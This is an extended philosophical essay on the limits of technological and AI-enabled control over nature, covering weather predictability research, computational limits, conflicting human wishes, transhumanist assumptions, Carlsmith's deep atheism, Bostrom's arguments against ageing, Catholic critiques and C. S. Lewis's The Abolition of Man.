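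In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids obey deterministic laws and yet, to any observer, look just like systems that involve chance. Weather systems contain smaller motions, down to gusts and eddies, in which errors double faster and then spread to the larger motions. Lutsko (2019) explains in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* that a model that resolves details of 5 kilometres instead of 10 gives only slightly longer forecasts, and that going down to 2.5 kilometres helps even less. If successive refinements added four days, then two, then one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days, however many instruments people built.

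Lutsko credits Lorenz with a rough calculation that put the forecast horizon at two weeks at most. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* instead traces the number to a 1960s circulation model in which errors doubled every five days, and suggests that longer forecasts may be possible. A known weakness of Lorenz's model, and the main objection discussed in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for one particular pattern of turbulence. Meteorologists have nonetheless widely accepted that the horizon is finite.

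Research with AI has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. They repeatedly adjusted the starting data for each forecast to bring it closer to the weather that actually followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such data. Vonich and Hakim infer that large-scale weather is probably predictable at least that far ahead.

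Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather in advance. The adjusted data may not be closer to the truth, either. They reduced the four-day error by 62 percent in GraphCast but by only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, so some of the adjustment was probably making up for faults in GraphCast. Tiny changes at the start of a chaotic system can also lead to very different futures, which makes it less surprising that one of them leads to the right future. Still, the match isn't trivial, since there were only 1.6 percent as many adjustable numbers as numbers to reproduce.

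AI weather models also seem to lack the process that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps forecasts skilfully for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, tiny errors grow quickly, more as they do in physics-based models, but its skill lasts only two days. They also trained a model to run backwards, and it reconstructed past weather for up to 6.5 days, which should be practically impossible because the atmosphere keeps losing information to friction and heat. The models apparently forecast so well partly because they have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

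Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that four newer AI models, which produce many possible forecasts at once, also struggled to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors, though the study tested only one starting date. It is hard to show that small errors don't matter using a model in which they don't grow quickly. Vonich and Hakim, however, suggest that small errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case leaving them out is not a serious flaw. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already found signs that large-scale errors often limit forecasts, which would mean that better observations could help more.

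Whether the limit on weather forecasts turns out to be two weeks or five, no one could know today if it will rain on a wedding next summer. People could still predict the average climate, estimate the odds of a wet day in June and build a roof, so this limit barely weakens the relief claim.

### Problems with no shortcut

Some questions would be too hard to compute even with perfect data. Suppose a city planner has to decide which of 500 proposed bus stops to build. There are 2<sup>500</sup> possible combinations. If the value of each stop depends on the others in a complicated enough way, the only sure method may be to search through all of them. A quantum computer could reduce the number of steps to roughly its square root, 2<sup>250</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>75</sup>. Lloyd's impossible laptop, running at full speed since the Big Bang, would have completed about 2 × 10<sup>68</sup> steps.

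Most computer scientists believe that many planning problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route, have no fast general solution. Nobody has proved this, and even if it is true, it applies only to exact answers in the worst cases. A planner doesn't need the best plan, and delivery companies find routes close to the shortest every day. Other questions have no general solution at all. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Similar results cover almost any question about what programs will do, so even a superintelligence would have no universal test for whether another machine was safe. It could still require machines to be built so that they were easy to check.

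In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argued that many natural processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can find out what they will do without working through every step. One of his examples, Rule 30, starts with a single black cell and colours each cell in the next row according to the three nearest cells above it. Nobody has found a formula that gives the colour of the millionth cell down the middle without working through the rows in between. Astronomers, by contrast, can directly calculate the date of an eclipse a century away.

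Wolfram hasn't proved that the weather or a living cell is computationally irreducible. Even if they are, a fast enough computer could work through every step before nature did. That wouldn't help in a world full of superintelligences, however, because simulating them all faithfully might take as much computing as they were using themselves.

### Steering without predicting

People can often control a system that they can't predict far ahead. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without any weather forecast, because it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it. Chaos can even make steering easier, since small pushes have large effects. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed nudges can keep a chaotic system close to a regular path. The person steering needs to predict only as far ahead as the next correction. If errors double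 every two days, they grow by about 40 percent between daily corrections, which is manageable.

This reply preserves much of the hope, especially in medicine. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic's blood sugar every few minutes and adjusts the insulin. It works without a forecast of what she will eat next month or data on what each of her cells is doing.

Steering a natural system requires sensors and a way to push hard enough in the right places, which nobody has for the atmosphere. It also requires the ability to correct mistakes. If someone released a self-copying organism into the sea and it behaved badly, there might be no way to remove it. People may also disagree about where to steer. Engineers who steer a hurricane away from Miami might send it to Havana, where people would have reason to steer it back.

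### When people want different things

Better technology might break up the hurricane and satisfy both cities. Greater wealth and power would settle many such conflicts, but not all. Winning a race is a positional good, because only one runner can come first. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) lists positional goods and control over other people as two important exceptions to the idea that technology could give us virtually anything. Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* discusses both but underplays them. He writes that someone may want to turn a mountain into candy while ten thousand other superintelligences have different plans for it. He also expects evolution to sustain competition for resources.

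An optimist could suggest holding more races until everybody wins one. That would help people who just want to be good at something, but not a woman who wants to be the best in the world at the one sport everybody watches. The optimist could also suggest that people use their control over their own minds to stop wanting to win. She might be happier if she deleted that wish, but she wouldn't have got what she wanted.

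Wishes about other people are even harder to fulfil. Suppose a man wants his neighbour to love him and she doesn't want to. At technological maturity, somebody could presumably adjust her feelings, but no technology can give both of them the final say over what she feels.

A machine also couldn't always settle a dispute by giving the group what it wants. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara share a valley and disagree about how to use it. Ann ranks a reservoir first, then a forest, then a town. Ben ranks the forest first, then the town, then the reservoir, and Cara ranks the town first, then the reservoir, then the forest. Two of the three prefer the reservoir to the forest, two prefer the forest to the town, and two prefer the town to the reservoir. Whichever option the machine chooses, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings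 of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The machine can still choose, but it has to decide whose wishes to override.

Rivals can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a child tosses a coin fairly and hides it, a superintelligence that can't observe the toss will correctly guess which side is up only half the time. Few real contests are this even, and a superintelligence with an army of robots would have other ways to win. But at most one rival could have total control, and two equally powerful superintelligences could both randomise their moves and keep secrets, so that neither could count on controlling the other.

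### Does AI defeat Hayek's argument?

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that even a planner with no rivals would fail for lack of knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts a planner would need are always scattered among people who know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which boats are about to sail half empty. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without learning that a mine has closed.

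AI weakens part of this argument. In the 1960s the Polish economist Oskar Lange already claimed that computers could do the market's calculations faster than the market. An AI planner could also read every invoice and warehouse sensor, and ask millions of people in ordinary language what they need. Hayek's point would now look dated if it were only that no office could gather and process so much information.

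His argument also covers knowledge that a cleverer planner would still struggle to get. A hospital manager who expects the planner to cut her budget will ask for more nurses than she needs, however clever the planner is. Other knowledge is practical skill that people can't put into words, and some preferences don't form until people have to choose, as when a family learns how much it wants a bigger kitchen only after seeing the bill. AI would also give the planner more to keep track of, because firms and households would have capable machines making their own plans. The planner could avoid some of these problems by watching everybody all the time or by shaping what they want, but few people would consider that a solution.

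Hayek's argument is therefore still an objection to one machine running a whole economy for everyone's benefit, but a much weaker one to technological maturity, since a mature civilisation could keep prices and local decisions and give everyone better tools.

### What "near-total" can mean

Much of the hope remains despite these limits. People, or their machines, might be able to put most of the matter within reach into most of the arrangements that physics allows, provided they kept measuring and correcting as they went and nobody with similar powers worked against them. That would be enough for many of the "almost magical powers" Bostrom describes, including most of those over disease, ageing and materials.

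Being unable to predict next month's weather would barely weaken the relief claim. It would also be consistent with the maturity claim, which is only that we could come close to what is feasible, because such a prediction may not be feasible.

The claim that people could have the world as they wish fails mainly because their wishes conflict, and only in small part because of physics. One person or machine might conceivably come close to this if everyone else lost their say. If power stays spread out, near-total control could at most mean that each person has a great deal of power over their own body, mind and home, and has to bargain with others about the rest.

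## What the hope assumes about nature, minds and value

Physics and other people's wishes limit how much control over nature a mature civilisation could have. Whether the transhumanist project of gaining that control through AI could work, and whether anyone should want it to, also depends on assumptions that its advocates rarely state. They assume that nature, including the mind, is a mechanism people can understand and rebuild, that intelligence is a general ability to steer outcomes, and that nature has no purpose or authority people must respect. Many also think that what is good depends on what minds want, and that the natural order is morally poor because it is full of suffering and death.

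### The mind as a mechanism

If nature is a mechanism, everything in it happens through regular causes, and anyone who knew those causes and could act on them could change the result. Medicine gives good evidence of this for the body. Changes to the brain also change mental life, which is evidence that the same is true of the mind. An anaesthetist can make a patient unconscious with a gas, and a small stroke can take away a person's speech but leave most of their understanding.

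This shows that the mind depends on the brain, which is enough for the adjustable moods on Bostrom's list. Uploading requires a stronger claim, that a mind is a pattern of activity and would still be the same mind if a computer ran it. It's hard to see how anyone could test this, because an emulation that only behaved like a particular person would also claim to be that person.

Embodied accounts of mind reject the stronger claim. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty observed in 1945 that a blind man with a familiar stick feels the kerb at its tip, without working out the kerb's position from the pressure on his palm. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, treats perception as something a whole animal does as it moves around. It draws on an experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except during sessions when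 one kitten walked about and pulled another in a small carriage. The kittens in each pair saw much the same things, but only those that walked learned to guide their paws by sight. Some embodied theorists add that things matter to an animal because it has to keep itself alive, and that a program has nothing at stake.

An advocate could reply that the computer should simulate a body and its surroundings too. That would take more computing power, and a critic could still doubt that a simulated stomach gets hungry, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But most theorists of embodied cognition don't believe in souls. They think the mechanism behind the mind extends beyond the brain, which makes a mind harder to copy but not harder to alter.

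People may also create minds without understanding them. Pope Leo XIV (2026) remarks in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, that developers "cultivate" today's systems more than they build them, and that nobody knows much about how the systems work inside. If future medicine for the mind were developed the same way, people could change themselves greatly but would struggle to predict the result.

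### Intelligence as the power to steer

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power and so question how much a clever machine could do. Other critics say that advocates define intelligence too narrowly. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, treats human intelligence as belonging to a whole person with a body, relationships and an openness to truth and goodness, and problem-solving as only one part of it. Leo XIV adds that people who treat intelligence as the measure of everything lose sight of affection, will and commitment.

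An advocate can accept most of this and call the ability something else. The hope requires a machine that can find ways to bring about chosen results in many fields, whether or not it is wise or deserves to be called intelligent. Progress in mathematics and biology gives some reason to expect that kind of ability.

But on this narrower definition, more intelligence doesn't by itself lead to better aims. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Deep Atheism and AI Risk* (2024), intelligence can help people uncover facts, spot bad arguments and understand their own psychology, but when it leads someone to give up an aim, it does so on the basis of another aim she already has. David Hume held much the same view of reason in the eighteenth century. The orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, applies this view to machines.

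### Whether nature has any authority

Aristotle thought that natural things have ends of their own, as an acorn has the end of becoming an oak. Someone who believes this has a reason to ask what a body is for before she redesigns it. Darwin explained how living things could come to fit their surroundings without anyone intending it, and the results often look careless. Carlsmith repeats the example of old elephants, which starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Natural selection does little to favour a further set because elephants that old have mostly finished breeding.

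Transhumanists conclude that being natural doesn't make something right. Max More cheekily argued on a mailing list in 1999 that changing nature is central to human nature. He saw this as refining humanity rather than getting rid of it. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* traces the outlook to Enlightenment humanism, in which people rely on reason and technology to improve their lives instead of praying for help. It adds that progress is possible but not inevitable.

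Someone who thinks nature has no purpose can still have good reason to leave it alone, because intervening can do unexpected harm. In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, and their poison has since killed native predators across much of northern Australia. This reason for caution weakens as people get better at predicting the effects of what they do. If nature had authority over people, however, they would owe it respect even if their predictions were perfect.

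### Why deep atheists trust neither nature nor reason

Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a basic mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence as sources of good outcomes. A deep atheist not only stops believing in God, as a shallow atheist does, but also stops trusting anything that might take God's place, such as tradition, evolution or reason. Carlsmith's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might kill everyone. After his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't believe the universe was evil, but that his anger burned to "remake the pattern of a world that permits this".

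The first ingredient is naturalism, which Carlsmith (2024), in a later lecture about his essays, takes to mean that no perfect being lies underneath reality. If such a being had made everything, a believer could trust that some good lay behind even the worst facts. Without one, there is no reason to expect what exists to be good. Carlsmith gives the analogy of shaking a box of sand, which is unlikely to produce a castle because very few arrangements of sand are castles. If good things are similarly rare, a world that nobody steers will mostly be neither good nor bad.

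As Carlsmith admits, this depends on what a person values. Someone who only wants to avoid suffering should be happy with a random box of sand, because sand doesn't suffer. He also says such guesses stop mattering once people look at what is actually there. For example, most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but he can point to his car.

The other ingredient is moral anti-realism, the view that no moral claim is true independently of what anyone wants or believes. In the version that concerns Carlsmith, what is valuable for an agent depends on its psychology, and agents with different starting points don't come to agree as they get smarter. A person who thinks hard about ethics may come to care about distant strangers, but a machine that cared only about paperclips might think just as hard and only become surer of what counts as a paperclip.

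Moral realists, among them C. S. Lewis, disagree. If they are right, a clever enough machine might discover that kindness is good, much as it might discover a theorem. Carlsmith thinks they face a dilemma. If moral truth has no effect on the natural world, we have no reason to think that our intuitions, which come from nature, match it. If it does affect the world, through our ability to reason, then we should expect aliens and AIs to agree with us about ethics as they would about arithmetic, and he doubts that they would. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't refute realism, since numbers don't seem to affect the natural world either and few people give up arithmetic because of that. A realist might also say that the machine would know what was good and not care, but that is no more reassuring than anti-realism.

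Naturalism gives a person no reason to expect good things from nature, and anti-realism gives her no reason to expect them from intelligence alone. She can still trust particular people and institutions that have earned it.

### How mistrust becomes a wish to control

Carlsmith borrows the Chinese words *yin*, for receiving and letting go, and *yang*, for acting and controlling. A deep atheist has few reasons for yin, because leaving something alone means trusting whatever will shape it instead. Nature is indifferent to her, and other minds may want different things. Competition rewards power, so anyone willing to sacrifice something good for more power has an advantage. If she wants a good future, then, someone who shares her values will have to steer it. In *Meditations on Moloch*, which Carlsmith discusses at length, Scott Alexander concluded that the only safe course was to install "a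 Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

Small disagreements could also become large ones. A libertarian and a utilitarian may support many of the same policies today, because governments have few options. Carlsmith suggests that if each could rearrange every atom in the universe, they might make worlds with little in common, though he calls this an intuition and says he has no tight argument for it. Anyone who finds it convincing has some reason to worry about what other people, even close friends, would do with such power, as well as what AIs would do.

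The case for mistrusting nature is stronger than the case for going from mistrust to control. A farmer who doesn't trust the weather can build a greenhouse without taking over the valley. Constant vigilance also takes a lot of effort, and Carlsmith agrees with the writer Kaj Sotala that the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify it. A bad process is worth replacing only if the replacement will be better. Carlsmith says that every parent makes mistakes, but that a child should overrule her parents only if she would make fewer. People also differ in how much they stand to gain from more control, and someone who would be content with good health and a house by the sea would gain little from the resources of a second galaxy.

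Carlsmith finds some versions of deep atheism plausible, and he warns against calling it false just because people could use it to justify frightening things. In response, he argues for keeping older habits of tolerance. If a man spends his weekends on a dull hobby in his own backyard, his neighbours may not rearrange the yard to give him more pleasure, though they may step in if he is torturing someone there. Carlsmith also defends an attitude he calls "green", after a colour in the card game Magic: The Gathering, which includes humility and some joy in encountering things one doesn't control. He thinks simple versions of it are mistaken, because smallpox was natural and people were right to eradicate it.

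### Nielsen's reply

Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, agrees that the universe looks indifferent but thinks this leaves out the surprising ability of small physical systems, such as human beings, to do mathematics, discover how their surroundings work and make them safer. He mentions immune systems, courts and cities, and the several billion people who can now expect enough food, an education and seventy or more years of life. None of this had to be possible, since we can imagine a universe that nobody inside it could understand or control. He calls his view "optimistic cosmism".

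Nielsen acknowledges an obvious objection, which is that people could only exist to observe a universe that was fairly hospitable to them. That explains why there is enough order for people to survive, but not why they can understand so much more than survival requires. Our ancestors survived for a very long time without knowing quantum mechanics.

Nielsen's point also makes the transhumanist position look odd, because transhumanists don't trust nature to produce good results but trust it completely to follow laws that people can learn and use.

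None of this guarantees that things will keep getting better. Nielsen takes seriously Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, roughly that technological progress will eventually produce something that destroys the civilisation that invents it. If so, the friendly places people build would be temporary. Nielsen says the prospect of superintelligence is testing his optimism. He also wonders whether "friendly" and "hostile" mean much outside the few species that have such attitudes. For example, a wasp larva that eats a caterpillar alive isn't being cruel, even though it horrifies us.

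### The moral case for changing nature

Many transhumanists argue from suffering and death more than from any theory about the universe. In *A Letter to Mother Nature*, which he read at a conference in Berkeley in 1999, More thanks nature for language, reason and empathy, then lists its faults. He complains that people fall ill, that they age and die "just as we're beginning to attain wisdom", and that they have poor memories, weak self-control and a tendency to hate outsiders. His seven proposed amendments to the human constitution would end compulsory ageing, sharpen the senses, improve memory and intelligence, and give people more choice over their emotions, genes and motives. The seventh would allow people to become partly non-biological. He wants each person to decide how long to live, and he promises to pursue the changes "cautiously yet boldly".

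In *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, Bostrom (2005) makes the case against ageing through a story. A dragon that nobody can kill demands ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. The victims are always old. Over the centuries people get used to this. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and wise men say that being eaten is part of what it means to be human. When engineers propose a weapon, the king's adviser on morality says it is a blessing that life is finite and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. A small boy interrupts the next speaker to say that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back.

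The story shows well how people find reasons to accept something terrible once they believe they can't change it, but not that every defence of a limited life is such an excuse. The dragon is also a separate creature, so the kingdom could kill it and otherwise carry on as before, whereas ageing affects when people have children, retire and hand over power. Someone could agree with the boy about his grandmother and still worry that a president might hold office for three hundred years.

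Bostrom extends the argument to wild animals in a footnote to *Deep Utopia*, quoted at length in the blog Bayesian Investor's *Book review*. He imagines advanced aliens who arrive on Earth and decide to preserve its natural splendour, including human "predators" such as psychopathic killers and death squads. The aliens would regret seeing healthy, peaceful people replace this diversity. Bostrom calls that attitude appallingly callous, and he means that people who want to preserve ecosystems for their beauty treat the animals in them the same way.

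Deep ecologists disagree. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, who coined the term deep ecology in 1973, held that living things have value whether or not they are useful to people. He and the American philosopher George Sessions later added that people have no right to reduce the richness and diversity of life except to satisfy vital needs. On this view, Bostrom's comparison fails because human society can do without death squads, whereas wolves and deer have shaped each other's evolution. The American forester Aldo Leopold, who had shot wolves as a young man, described how deer multiplied once the wolves were gone, stripped the mountains bare and starved.

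A mature civilisation might avoid this by giving the deer contraceptives and the wolves artificial meat. Næss's followers would say that it had turned the forest into a zoo. Here the two sides do disagree about value. Bostrom's argument is about what happens to each animal, while deep ecologists also care about species, rivers and whole landscapes, which don't want anything. If what is good depends on what minds want, a river matters only because somebody cares about it, though many people do. But the deer's wish not to be eaten would count too, which is awkward for deep ecologists.

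Nobody knows how bad nature is overall. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and nearly all the young die soon after hatching. These deaths involve either immense suffering or hardly any, depending on whether the young feel anything. People who dwell on nature's cruelty can also choose their evidence badly. Yudkowsky wrote that when a biologist bred beetles from groups with low populations, the adults evolved to eat more of the young. Carlsmith checked the paper Yudkowsky cited and found that those beetles ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control group did.

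### The reversal test

Even people who accept that nature makes mistakes may feel that human life is about right as it is. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that this feeling often comes from status quo bias, a preference for whatever happens to exist, and proposed a way to check for it.

Suppose people live to 80 on average and a new treatment would raise this to 100. A critic objects that people would get bored and the world would get crowded. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether lowering the average to 60 would be good. If she says no, she must think 80 is close to the best possible length. That would be quite a coincidence, and somebody in 1900 could have said the same about 50. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Reversal test*, only a few of the many values a quantity could take can be better than the values around them, so the critic has to explain why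 the present value should be one of the few.

The critic may be able to explain why the present level is best, as Bostrom and Ord accept. Hardly anyone would want to raise or lower their body temperature by three degrees, and a doctor can explain why 37 degrees suits the body. Lifespan is harder to defend this way, because natural selection favours what helps animals to reproduce and does little for people in their eighties. The critic could also object that the change itself would be disruptive, since people have arranged pensions, careers and marriages around lives of about eighty years. But the disruption would mostly affect the first few generations, while the benefits would continue.

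A deeper objection is that people can value something because it exists and they have a history with it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a conservatism of this kind. A mother doesn't think her son is the best possible child, but she would refuse to exchange him for a slightly better one, and she wouldn't be making a mistake.

A second version of Bostrom and Ord's test helps to answer this. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and doctors prevent the loss with a safe and permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless somebody prevents the gain. Few people would want to prevent it, so people don't seem very attached to their present level of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord conclude that, if we judge by consequences, the case for cognitive enhancement is very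 strong.

However, somebody who objects to enhancement as an act can answer consistently. She can accept the therapy as protection against harm and then leave the water alone, without approving of the same therapy for healthy people. The test also works best for one quantity at a time. It can support extending life from 80 years to 100, but it offers little guidance on living to 1,000 and none on uploading, which isn't a point on a scale.

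### The technocratic paradigm

Catholic critics object most to the attitude behind the project. In *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis wrote that people used to work with what nature offered but now try to extract everything they can from it. He called this way of thinking the technocratic paradigm. His successor, Leo XIV, describes it as letting efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal, social and economic decisions.

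Leo developed the critique in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which the Vatican released in May 2026. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) highlights his comparison of the AI race to the Tower of Babel. He contrasts Babel with the biblical story of Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section. Leo writes that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, but he objects to people seeing themselves as projects to optimise. He argues that a society that thinks of human beings as something to perfect or surpass can more easily accept that some lives are worth less than others.

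The forced sterilisations of the twentieth century show that this fear is reasonable. More would reply that his amendments, unlike the eugenicists' programmes, leave each person free to choose. That difference matters, but it gives limited protection to someone whose employer prefers enhanced staff.

Leo also defends human limits. He thinks it is right to relieve suffering, but that people often learn compassion and generosity through illness, failure and loss, and that eliminating suffering entirely would also extinguish love and desire. The history of medicine is evidence against the broad claim that people love less when they suffer less. Two centuries ago, nearly half of all children died before they grew up. Far fewer parents lose a child now, and there is no sign that they love their children less. The narrower claim, that love would not survive the end of all suffering, is more plausible,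 since it's hard to imagine loving someone and not minding if they died. This is a problem for Pearce, who hopes to abolish suffering, but less of a problem for Bostrom's thousand-year lives, which would still end in accidents and therefore in grief.

Leo doesn't want people to be satisfied with what they are, either. He says Christians have long hoped to become "more than human", but through God's grace. Fedorov, who was also a Christian, thought people had to do the work themselves. A deep atheist thinks nobody else is there to do it, so she can't accept Leo's alternative. But she could still accept his warning about optimisation, which resembles the philosopher Michael Sandel's argument about treating life as a gift.

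### Which assumptions the hope needs

Every version of the hope assumes that nature, including the human brain and body, follows regular causes that people can discover and use. The embodied and Catholic critiques give little reason to doubt this. Only the hope of living on as software requires the mind to be a pattern that a computer could run, and this assumption has the least evidence. Expecting AI to achieve this control also assumes that intelligence is a fairly general ability to steer outcomes, though that ability could consist of many separate skills.

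The relief claim requires almost no other assumptions. A pope, a deep ecologist and a transhumanist can all support a malaria vaccine without agreeing on what nature is for. Disagreement about nature's authority matters once people want to redesign human beings or whole ecosystems. Advocates then have to show that other reasons can outweigh any respect we owe nature, though they don't have to show that we owe it none.

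The hope does not depend on anti-realism about value. A utilitarian who believes that suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks has just as much reason as an anti-realist to want control over disease and pain. Anti-realism matters more to Yudkowsky's fears than to Kurzweil's optimism. If anything, realism would make pursuing the hope safer, because machines might then discover what is good and act on it.

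Advocates need to show that some natural conditions are bad, though not that nature is bad as a whole, and that the people or machines in charge would do better. More's letter and Bostrom's fable give plenty of support for the first claim and very little for the second. The second claim matters more as the control sought increases, because someone who replaces a single gene has to be right about that gene, while Alexander's Gardener would have to be right about everything.

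## Whether power over nature becomes power over people

Somebody would have to choose the goals of Alexander's Gardener, and everyone else would have to live with that choice. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, described much the same problem in *The Abolition of Man*, a set of three lectures from 1943. He argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as their tool.

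Lewis opened the third lecture (online edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015) with a man dying of tuberculosis who told a friend that "Man has Nature whacked". The man knew that he was a casualty on the winning side. Lewis had nothing against medicine, but he wanted to know who was winning.

### Lewis's argument

1. Every new power over nature belongs to some people, who can use it on others or withhold it. The owners of an aeroplane can refuse to carry a passenger, and they can also drop bombs on her.
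2. Earlier generations gain power over later ones. With contraception and selective breeding, for example, living people decide who will be born, and the unborn have no say.
3. One generation eventually masters human nature itself, through eugenics, conditioning before birth, and education based on a perfected psychology. It can then fix the values of everyone who comes later. Only a few members of that generation will hold this power, and Lewis calls them the Conditioners.
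4. The Conditioners have no standard for choosing which values to produce. They see conscience as something they manufacture, so it can't tell them what to manufacture. That leaves their own impulses, which come from things like heredity, digestion and the weather.

Lewis concluded that humanity's final victory over nature would put everyone under the power of a few people, whom nature would in turn control through their moods. He distinguished this problem from the misuse of science, which better morals could cure. Public ownership wouldn't solve it either, because governments would still have power over citizens, and the living would still have power over their descendants.

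### Gaining power without taking it from others

In his 2024 essay *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith thinks Lewis's argument starts carelessly. Lewis counts both selling a woman a plane ticket and bombing her as power over her, even though the ticket gives her a new option and the bomb takes away all her options. The total amount of power can also grow. The end of smallpox made parents everywhere more able to keep their children alive, and no other group lost a similar amount of power. But Carlsmith agrees that new tools often bring new ways to dominate people. The power to withhold something also matters more when people can't do without it. A diabetic is far better off with insulin, for example, but she depends on the company that makes it.

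The point about generations is stronger, because people who don't exist yet can't bargain. Lewis recognised that each generation resists its predecessors by rebelling against tradition, so he imagined one dominant age that breaks free of its ancestors and binds all its descendants. This age is the thirtieth century in the Distributed Proofreaders Canada text and the hundredth in the text Carlsmith quotes. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that AI could bring something similar much sooner. Even if everyone alive had an equal say in the values of the future, they might be vastly outnumbered by the people who would live by those values.

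Choosing who will exist is different from changing the values of someone who already does. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. A bystander diverts it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. This isn't the same as breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain. Bob can think for as long as he likes before he acts, and he is no less free because someone foresaw his choices. Carlsmith's position is a form of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes. If someone learned that a powerful being had created her because she would have her present goals, she would still be as free to quit her job as she was before.

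This is a good answer to Lewis's suggestion that designed people must be slaves, but it doesn't show that designing people is harmless. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Each copy could be as free as Bob, but there would be nobody left who disagreed.

### With and without a moral truth

Lewis's claim about the Conditioners depends on the Tao, a Chinese word he uses for an objective morality that he thinks traditions around the world have recognised. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country teaches his son a rule that binds them both. Lewis compares him to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who merely finds patriotic sons useful is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

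Carlsmith accepts that much of this would hold if moral realism were true. People who thought morality was only a preference might miss real moral truths and do terrible things with their power. Even if they happened to act rightly, they would believe they were imposing their own will. But a moral truth wouldn't entitle anyone to force other people to believe it, just as being a Christian doesn't commit a person to supporting the Inquisition.

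If realism is false, Lewis's argument condemns almost everybody. A mother who teaches her two-year-old to share is helping to form his values, not just helping him discover them. Without a Tao, Lewis would have to call her a poultry-keeper too. Carlsmith concludes that this idea of tyranny is too broad. He also points out that Lewis doesn't say what people should do if there is no Tao, and that the frightening consequences of a belief aren't evidence against it.

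Lewis thought the Conditioners could not use duty to decide whether to preserve duty, because duty "cannot also be the judge". Carlsmith replies that people can use their present values to judge the values they might create. People offered the chance to make their grandchildren love cruelty can refuse because they themselves hate cruelty. Similarly, people who could redefine "dog" to mean a cat can still talk sensibly about dogs now.

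Carlsmith seems right that the Conditioners could keep their consciences, but those consciences might not be good. Lewis doubted that anyone in history had stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it kindly, and someone could share this doubt without believing in the Tao.

Anti-realists still need a way to distinguish persuasion from conditioning. Carlsmith has no complete theory, but he thinks it matters whether people consent, whether they understand what they are agreeing to, and how the influence works. He is happy for someone to try to change his mind with a thought experiment, but not by directly adjusting his neurons. He makes an exception for defence, and would fire a dart that makes a Nazi permanently kind if that were the only way to stop him from shooting five children. He would not use such a dart on a law-abiding woman who likes stacking boxes of paperclips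 in her backyard.

### Does treating people as raw material make them so?

Lewis also thought that the Conditioners' way of looking at people would change what people are: "if man chooses to treat himself as raw material, raw material he will be". He believed that scientists had always gained power over things by ignoring part of what they studied, as a logger ignores a tree's beauty, and that the loss was often worth it. But he thought that treating humans the same way would be a mistake, like that of a man who finds that a new stove halves his fuel bill and concludes that two will heat his house for nothing.

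Taken literally, the claim is hard to defend, because if values are part of nature, they were part of it before anyone studied a brain. Carlsmith also sees a tension in Lewis's position, since a tree's beauty can't both be objective and disappear when the logger stops noticing it.

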